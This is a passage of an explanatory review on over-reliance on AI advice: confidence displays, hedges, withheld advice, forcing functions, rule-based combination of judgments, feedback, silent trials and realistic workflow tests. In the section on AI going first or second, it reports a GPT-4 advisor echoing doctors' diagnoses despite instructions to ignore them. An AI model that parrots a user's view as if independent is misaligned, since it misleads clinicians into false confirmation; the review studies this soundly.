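A chatbot can convey confidence without showing a number. Its answers are usually fluent whether or not they are true, and people may take fluency as a sign of knowledge. Sánchez considers this a plausible cause of automation bias but found no direct test of it in the clinical studies he reviewed.

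In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested how a model's explanations affect people's confidence in its answers. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), people were better at judging which answers were likely to be right. This is good evidence that wording affects what people believe about an answer, although they don't always act on that belief.

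The wording of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. Mentioning uncertainty without the "I" was less effective. Perhaps people are used to asking someone else when a speaker says "I'm not sure", but read an impersonal hedge as a formality.

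Hedging can also make people doubt right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedged wording reduced both acceptance and users' confidence without making their decisions more accurate. A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model hedges on both equally often, its users will reject more of its good advice along with the bad. The notice under many chat windows that the AI can make mistakes has the same limitation, because it is identical for every answer.

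An answer may also contain several claims, only some of which are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore tested displays at different levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could check them by searching the web or following links. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single bar for the whole answer, based on the model's own estimate. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each argument. The fourth group saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

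The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less elsewhere, perhaps because they examined the AI's uncertainty instead of looking up the facts. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Marking doubtful words may have increased agreement because a few red words in a long answer made the rest look certain. The shading also showed how probable the model found each word, not whether the word was true. A word could be dark red because the model gave "often" and "frequently" similar probabilities, while a false dosage would stay unmarked if the model gave it a high probability. Because the bar and the diagram used different methods to estimate uncertainty, the experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused the differences.

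### A traffic light for wrong advice

Doctors may benefit from a simpler signal. In a second trial, reported in 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a confidence rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families, and it appeared as a number and a traffic light, with red for low confidence.

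Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the confidence cues. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results for a confidence display, because the participants were professionals and the display was easy to produce, but the improvement could be anywhere from slight to large.

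The trial tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so either could have produced the gain. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. Half of the trial's recommendations were wrong, so a benchmark figure much above 50% would have encouraged too much trust. The gain is also an average over the doctors' reasoning on all six cases, so it doesn't show whether they accepted a smaller share of the wrong recommendations.

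The planted errors may have made the light look better than it would be in a hospital. Researchers wrote them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same errors. ChatGPT's own errors may come from a misleading case description or an outdated guideline that all of the models learned. The other models could then make the same mistake, and the light would be green for a wrong recommendation.

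A wrongly green light could be worse than no light because it tells a busy doctor that this case doesn't need checking. Suppose reviewers without a light catch 40% of an AI's errors. With a light, they catch 70% of the errors marked red, but only 10% of those marked green because they hardly look at them. If s is the share of errors that the light marks red, then

share of errors caught = 0.7 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.6 × s

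This exceeds 40% only if the light marks more than half of the errors red. A light that marks 80% of them red would raise the share caught to 58%, but one that marks only 30% red would lower it to 28%. In general, call the share of errors that people catch without a light b, the share they catch under a red light r and the share they catch under a green light g. The light reduces missed errors only if

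**s > (b − g) ÷ (r − g)**

The more people relax when they see green, the better the light has to be. A developer can measure s by running the light on known errors, but b, r and g depend on how people behave, so measuring them requires testing the light with its users. An average gain like the one in the trial can't be used to work out g, and it could hide a few serious errors that doctors missed because the light was green.

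### Why agreement can look like proof

When a light shows the average of several models' ratings, their agreement counts as evidence. People also treat agreement as evidence when they see it, even if it means nothing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave a verdict on each price based on the car's photographs and specifications. Half of the participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

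The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. But when the assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of right verdicts that people accepted from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the share of wrong verdicts that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%.

When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People accepted 69.4% of right verdicts and rejected 46.7% of wrong ones with the breakdown, compared with 68.8% and 46.2% without it. Disagreement was not evidence of an error either, so they were right to ignore it. Their mistake was to treat agreement as confirmation, because both assessments came from GPT-5.1 and were not independent.

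The display still made decisions slightly better overall. Correct decisions rose by 3.8 percentage points on the cars where the assessments agreed, because participants accepted more of the AI's verdicts and the AI was more accurate than they were. With a worse AI or better-informed buyers, the same change in behaviour could have lowered accuracy. The figures for wrong verdicts are less reliable than the rest, because the AI was wrong about only 16 cars in the pool, eight with agreeing assessments and eight with conflicting ones.

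In many real systems, disagreement probably does predict errors. Participants here couldn't learn whether it did, because they weren't told what it meant and never found out which verdicts were right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability. For example, the screen could show that the verdict is right 85% of the time when the assessments agree and 60% when they don't, if testing supports those figures. Without that information, people may respond to any disagreement with general suspicion. Their paper cites work by Lu and colleagues in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether or not the AI was right.

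### When the AI gives no advice

A system can also express doubt by giving no advice. If the insurer's software advised only on the letters where its confidence was 90%, its advice would be right 90% of the time instead of 75%. Staff would have to sort the other 400 letters alone, including 210 that the software would have sorted correctly. Withholding advice is worthwhile only if staff sort those 400 letters better alone than with the software's help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people struggled with the same cases where the AI had low confidence, and knowing its confidence did not improve their decisions.

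Withholding advice also affects how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The second group had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose at random which advice to withhold. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

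The effect of sometimes withholding advice depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 with the highest self-ratings, acceptance of the final advice was 38.2% if the AI had always given advice and 53.3% if it had sometimes withheld it. Among the other 340, acceptance was 73.4% and 68.1% respectively, although that fall could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the withheld advice.

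The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. Those who had gaps in the advice accepted 60.6% before the first gap and 67.2% afterwards. The group with gaps also reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this lower effort, but they estimate that it accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

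The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The experiment therefore can't show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. The system also never withheld advice because its confidence was low, as a real one might. If people learn that a system withholds advice on hard cases, they may take more care with those cases. But they may also assume that any advice they do receive is reliable, which would mislead them in the same way as a wrongly green light.

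When an aid gives no message, the meaning can also be ambiguous, as it was in Skitka's flying task. A screening system that leaves a scan unmarked might have found nothing or might have been unable to assess it. The display has to show which, because a person still needs to examine any scan the system couldn't assess.

### What a test of the display has to measure

Designers usually begin by asking users whether they understand a display and like it. Both matter, because a doctor who thinks that a 16% alert means 90% will misuse it, and staff may ignore a screen they hate. But the answers don't show whether decisions will improve. The engineer with the pump could understand the 80% and still forget to consider the flood. Markus, Daling and colleagues also note that people tend to prefer numbers to symbols and claim to understand percentages, although many have trouble interpreting probabilities.

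A useful test compares people who see the uncertainty display with people who get the same advice without it. It records how often each group accepts right and wrong advice, separately for each colour or level of confidence. It should count wrong advice with a green light separately, and also right advice with a red light, because a display that casts doubt on good recommendations can make people slower and less accurate.

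The test should also record what people do before they decide. The diagram in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reduced outside checking without increasing agreement, and a study that recorded only final answers would have missed this. People's confidence in their decisions is also worth recording, if the researchers compare it with whether those decisions were right. A display that lowers everyone's confidence improves their judgment only if their confidence falls more on the cases they get wrong.

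Finally, the results need to be broken down by type of user. In the experiment on withheld advice, acceptance rose by 15.1 points in the smaller group and fell by 5.3 points in the larger one, so the average change, weighted by group size, was almost zero.

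## Which other changes to the workflow reduce over-reliance?

People can use a confidence display to decide which advice to doubt, but they still have to check that advice. Other changes to the workflow are meant to make checking easier or make it harder to skip, and one removes the advice altogether.

### Explanations and evidence

Showing users the AI's reasons may not help them spot its mistakes, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle chatbots' mistakes in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, and report that explanations alone can make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. In one experiment, explanations also made answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' study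 reacted similarly to GPT-4's written reasons.

Citing sources seems to work better. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. If so, an explanation should help when it shows the user exactly where to look. An accountant who reads "this invoice is suspicious because the total is unusually high" still has to go through the whole invoice, but can confirm or dismiss "lines 4 and 9 charge for the same delivery" in a few seconds.

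In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of an AI's verdicts when people could also open the evidence. They had 208 online participants act as fact-checkers on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill will never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

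| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who saw one were much less likely to open all the evidence. This did no detectable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents. It could do harm if explanations misreport their sources, since people who don't open the sources can't notice the errors.

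Warren and colleagues argue that the evidence helped people judge the AI. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The experiment does suggest that convenience matters. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside pages only 10–28% of the time. Participants also had little else to do, and there was no penalty for choosing "do more research". They chose it for 27% of the correct verdicts, and each of those choices would mean extra work in a newsroom.

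Easy access to the evidence can also make the AI redundant. In pilot sessions, people had unlimited time and had to judge the claim itself. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added the time limit and asked about the verdict instead. People who read everything themselves might be accurate enough for an employer, but the AI would hardly save them any time.

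### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three. Online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first.

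When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. Those who had to click to see it, wait for it or answer first followed it 48% of the time, and they chose the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same cases right, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate, even with these features. There were no significant differences between the three features.

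Overall, people found the right ingredient in 57% of meals with the forcing functions and 56% without them. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to about 67%. People rejected much more of the wrong advice and only a little more of the right advice, but right advice was three times as common, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. Forcing functions are therefore most useful where accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

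The forcing functions made user ratings modestly worse. On a five-point scale, people rated the system's complexity at 2.95 with the forcing functions and 2.64 without them. They didn't find the task more difficult, and small falls in trust and in willingness to use the system could have been due to chance. However, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its design from a satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong one.

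Some features take more time than others. A 30-second wait on each of 120 insurance claims would take an hour of a reviewer's day, although the reviewer could spend that time reading the claims. Pressing a button takes almost no time, but people may learn to do it without thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing functions mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. Agreement with the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among the half of participants who enjoyed it more. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been due to chance. But the two halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively. The difference between the halves was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement. The people who enjoyed effortful thinking more were also the ones who trusted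 and liked the system less with the forcing functions.

A later experiment supports the answer-first version. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people who had to answer first accepted less of the AI's bad advice, especially under time pressure. Both experiments used online participants on invented tasks, so they provide little evidence about how professionals would respond to the same extra step every day for a year.

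### Should the AI go first or second?

Asking for the person's answer first might be less useful when that person is a doctor and the AI is usually right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to act as a colleague. Of these, 27 doctors read the AI's opinion on a written case before giving their own. The other 43 worked out their own answers first, then pasted them into the chat with the case. The AI could then show both groups where its opinion and the doctor's agreed and differed, and briefly critique each diagnosis.

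Doctors averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The second group had averaged 75% before using the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the AI answering second to 7.6 points in favour of it answering first. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

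Showing the AI's opinion first had a clearer advantage for the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. Doctors scored 8.9 points higher on these when they saw the AI's opinion first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also spent about 10.5 minutes on each case, compared with 11.5 when the AI's opinion came second. This time difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, which widened it to about a minute and a half.

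These results don't show that putting the AI first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so a doctor who copied it would have done well. Seeing the AI's opinion first might do more harm with a worse AI, or on cases it gets wrong. After the second group of doctors consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%, which gives some idea of how often good answers get worse. The researchers couldn't count this for doctors who saw the AI first, because those doctors had given no earlier answers.

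The trial also showed that the AI giving a second opinion was much more likely to repeat the doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had received them beforehand, but only 3% of the time if it hadn't. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, as people did with the matching assessments of car prices in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. Software can avoid the problem by generating and saving the AI's opinion before giving the AI the doctor's diagnoses.

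### Combining separate judgments by a rule

Keeping the two opinions separate also makes it possible to combine them without asking anyone to judge the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If the two agree, their shared answer is final.
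4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and the majority answer is final.

Suppose people are right in a share p of yes/no cases and the AI is right in a share a. If they all make their mistakes independently, then

accuracy of the rule = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

A second person can decide the cases where the first person and the AI disagree. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, this rule is right in 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6% of cases, which is better than either alone. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, and the other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. The rule needs the second person in 38% of cases. The assumption of independence is generous, though, because cases that are hard for people are often hard for the AI too.

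Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated the rule on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 real decisions on problems such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether an offender would be arrested again. On average, the rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, with gains between 0.2 and 6.6 points. It required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

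The gain came from reducing under-reliance. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, only 34% switched to its answer after seeing it, while a second person who judged the case alone reached that answer 71% of the time. But the rule also lets through more of the AI's errors than ordinary advice does. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the AI's answer kept their own 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

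The rule was still more accurate overall than ordinary advice because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The rule was 10.4 points more accurate where the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate where the AI was wrong. In 100 typical cases, that means about eight more correct decisions where the AI is right and about three fewer where it is wrong. Ordinary advice would be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer from the AI does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

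The comparison also slightly favours the rule because it uses 122 to 149 human judgments per 100 cases, while advice uses 100. Some of the rule's advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments separate. A fairer comparison would let people with AI advice also ask a colleague about difficult cases. In addition, no real teams carried out the procedure. The second person in the simulation didn't know that anyone disagreed about the case, whereas a real one would know and might guess which answer came from the AI.

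The rule also needs a clear choice between two answers, because with more options all three judgments could differ. It needs a competent second person too. On fake hotel reviews, which people judged correctly only 51% of the time, the rule did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations. It helps most when the second person performs strongly, so a hospital could have junior doctors judge every scan and senior doctors judge only those where there is a disagreement.

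### Feedback and training

People might also get better at judging an AI's advice if they found out when it was wrong, but most experiments don't tell them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback in any condition.

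The reanalysis found that feedback may determine whether explanations help. When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps feedback teaches people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany the AI's mistakes.

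This is weak evidence that feedback causes the improvement. None of the studies gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern held after adjusting for several other features of the studies, but only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. The results are also for overall performance, which can improve without any fall in over-reliance.

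Feedback at work can also mislead people, as it did the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. Banks have a similar problem, because when a loan officer follows an AI's advice to refuse a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Old cases with known answers would give officers better practice, especially if they included some that the AI got wrong.

Classroom training is easier to arrange than good feedback, but knowing in general that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to protect people much. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors lowered the scores of doctors who had been trained in AI. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped, but it didn't prevent the drop. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical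 students used its diagnostic advice.

Telling people where a particular model fails looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues, whose work that review also covers, found that descriptions of a model's typical failures helped people catch errors and rely on the model more appropriately in three kinds of task. Staff may therefore benefit more from an hour on the mistakes their company's own system made last month than from an hour on how language models work. The descriptions would need updating whenever the model changes.

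### Pointing out a decision without recommending one

Software can also tell people that a decision is important and leave the decision to them. In a Wharton School article, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal, and they call a recommendation of what to do an action signal. They tested both on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. At critical moments in some games, an AI showed players the best move. In other games it only told them that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

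When players were shown the best move, they did best at the critical moment but made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Attention signals helped less at the critical moment, but players also played better afterwards. Both kinds of signal were better overall than no help. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the attention signal alone. Weaker players benefited less, presumably because knowing that a move matters is little help if you can't find a good one.

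The researchers think that the recommended moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. Another possible reason is that players didn't understand the positions the best move led to. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a move is optimal only if the play after it is also optimal, which a person may not manage. Someone who sacrifices a queen on an AI's recommendation could think as hard as ever and still fail to find the winning continuation. Hiding the move should help if the problem is lost effort, but if the problem is unfamiliar positions, it might be better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player knows how to follow up.

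The chess AI's moves were highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention signals reduce over-reliance. Because these signals don't recommend an action, people can't accept a wrong recommendation, but they may stop looking carefully at cases without a signal. Signals also take time to act on, and Poulidis and colleagues recommend explicit instructions in emergencies, such as when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

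### Comparing the remedies

The effects below come from different tasks and different groups of people, so they give only a rough basis for choosing between remedies.

| Remedy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | Often rises | Often falls | A few seconds or more of reading | Moderate; results vary by task |
| Sources or evidence beside the advice | Probably falls | Unclear | Time to read them | Moderate for cited sources, weak for documents on the same screen |
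| Click, wait or answer first | Falls | Probably rises slightly | From one click to 30 seconds or more | Moderate; online participants on invented tasks |
| AI second instead of first | Not measured | Not measured | About a minute per case | Weak; one trial with no planted errors |
| Separate judgments combined by rule | More AI errors get through | Falls substantially | A second person in 22–49% of cases | Moderate; simulated from real judgments |
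| Feedback with explanations | May fall | May fall | Time to find and show the right answers | Weak; no direct comparison |
| General warnings | Little or no change | Little or no change | Almost none | Limited and mixed |
| Descriptions of the model's typical failures | Probably falls | May fall | Short training, repeated when the model changes | Limited but promising |
| Attention signals | Not measured | Not measured | More thought at each signal | Weak; one chess experiment with accurate signals |

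## How is a realistic workflow test built?

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from people doing invented tasks online. An employer who wants to know whether a remedy works with its own staff has to run a workflow test. Suppose a bank plans to give its fraud analysts an AI that recommends whether to release or hold each suspicious payment. The bank should start by writing down what the analysts decide and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

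A test that only counts mistakes can make a new screen look better even when it loses the bank money. Releasing a fraudulent payment might cost £2,000, and holding a genuine one might cost £50 in staff time and apologies. If the new screen prevents ten wrongly held payments but lets one more fraud through, the analysts make nine fewer mistakes, but the bank is £1,500 worse off.

Harm is harder to price in medicine, so researchers may list hazards instead. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before judging the safety of a system that recommends treatments for it. Listing the hazards first stops testers from deciding, after seeing everyone follow a recommendation, that it was harmless.

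Someone also has to watch which records the analysts open now, whom they ask, how often the phone interrupts them and how long a payment takes, because the official procedure may leave out the shortcuts people use. Observers can't always record what they see, though. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study with 14 participants in an intensive care unit for heart and chest patients, the researchers could not film, take photographs or record sound. They took written notes for five of the interviews and accept that they may have missed some detail.

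### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but the staff who decide don't see its output. This is a safe way to find out whether the model works where people will use it.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random infant with an obstruction than to one without, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. If they had gone straight to a study with doctors, they would have measured how doctors respond to a model that did no better than guessing.

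A silent trial also lets the bank measure how often the AI is wrong on the bank's own payments, and collect real mistakes to use later in the test. Both require someone to establish which payments were fraudulent, and some frauds take weeks to come to light. Medical researchers often skip this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. They overwhelmingly reported technical scores such as the AUC, and far fewer checked the model's output against what was wrong with the patients. They also reported relatively little about how people would use the tool.

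According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. An international project called CANAIRI is drafting some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. Even a thorough silent trial can't measure over-reliance, because clinicians don't see the tool's advice.

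### How real does the test have to be?

The cheapest test uses simulated users instead of people. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates psychologists who accept, change or defer an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress. The study ran 480,000 simulations based on 276 recorded interviews and reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%.

That figure is not evidence about psychologists, because the higher acceptance was probably a consequence of the simulation's rules. The researchers set the starting weight for accepting a rating at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the patient's risk score. Another rule turned an override into an acceptance if the override was not likely enough to begin with. The simulation is still useful for tasks such as finding broken buttons and decisions that the software fails to log. A language model playing the user is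 less mechanical, but the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' trial did much better than real people.

Researchers can use written cases, like those in Qazi and colleagues' trials, to see how real professionals respond to advice, and can give every participant the same errors. A full simulation adds a room, equipment and colleagues. In supervised live use, staff work on real cases while someone else checks their decisions before they take effect.

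| Setting | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Software faults, and what would follow if people behaved as assumed | How people actually behave |
| Written cases | How often people accept identical right and wrong advice | What they do amid interruptions, or whom they would ask |
| Full simulation | Where people look, whether they ask for help and how colleagues influence them | Habits that form over months, or how real consequences affect people |
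| Supervised live use | Whether the tool suits real caseloads and shifts | How people handle rare, serious errors, unless it runs for a long time |

The bank could test in several of these settings in turn, fixing problems that are easy to fix before it takes analysts away from their work. It shouldn't skip the test in one setting because the result in the previous one was good.

### A simulated ward with unsafe advice

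*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in a simulated intensive care ward in London. The ward had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts, handover notes and a nurse played by a researcher. Thirty-eight doctors with recent intensive care experience each saw six patients with sepsis, one at a time. For each patient, they chose a dose of fluids and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the patient the AI's recommended doses.

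The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The doctors knew that the AI had done well on old patient data but nobody had tested it on new patients.

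Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, but they would still have let through about 13 unsafe recommendations and stopped about 44 safe ones.

The study's summary says doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice, a higher figure because it includes doctors who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have rejected it. Asking for help is a safeguard, but much of it had little to do with the AI, since doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation. That share was 57% after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one.

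On a busy ward, the figure would probably be lower than 83%. Festor and colleagues made the unsafe doses extreme, which they acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. The doctors faced no time pressure and had no other patients waiting. The task was also slightly unfamiliar, because intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose.

The simulation showed how doctors responded to pressure from a colleague, which a written case would have missed. After each doctor decided about one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change their mind. Two junior doctors gave in and let the unsafe dose go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a colleague can talk a doctor out of a correct rejection.

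Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, half of the group. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that these doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. They did not look clearly more at the explanations beside the advice, although the group was too small to rule out a difference. In the main study, they didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often either. They apparently noticed that something was wrong with the advice without using the explanations or records to find out what. Doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful, so a questionnaire would have given the designers poor guidance.

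### The people and their working conditions

Medical device makers have an established procedure for tests like this, called usability engineering or human factors engineering. The consultancy Emergo by UL (2023) describes the international standard IEC 62366-1 as a general blueprint that many regulators outside the United States accept. The US Food and Drug Administration has its own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*.

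The FDA distinguishes two stages of testing. Formative tests happen while the design can still change. They can be informal, and participants may think aloud as they work. The final test, called human factors validation, uses the finished design and covers every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA does not accept thinking aloud in this test because people don't do it at work. Thinking aloud could also make them check advice more carefully than usual.

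Participants in the final test have to represent the people who will use the device, and the manufacturer's employees should almost never take part. Participants should get the same training as real users and then wait at least an hour, or sometimes days, before the test, because people forget. The bank would therefore need to include night-shift analysts and recent recruits as well as the enthusiasts who helped design the tool, and to train them with a ten-minute video if that is what analysts will get.

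The FDA also wants the test to include any conditions that might affect use, such as dim lighting, several alarms at once, distractions and multitasking. For the bank, that means the usual mix of payments, a ringing phone and the usual hourly target. Some cases should arrive half finished from the previous shift, with only a short note. If each person handles a whole case alone, the test would miss communication failures like the one at Kenwood High School.

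### Choosing what to compare

A workflow test needs results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Getting the AI's result takes little extra work, because testers can score its advice on the same cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care doctors an AI's advice on six complex cases, the kind on which it had performed worst. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Doctors who got a less prescriptive kind of advice chose it 42.9% of the time.

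The doctors clearly improved on the AI, but only a comparison with a group working without its advice could show whether the AI helped them. That group should have the colleagues, checklists and older software that staff normally use. Otherwise, the test can overstate the AI's benefit over current practice.

If the bank also wants to test a remedy, such as a confidence display, it needs another group that gets the same advice without the display. It should assign analysts to groups at random, because if each team chose, the keenest people would probably end up with the display.

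### Planting the errors

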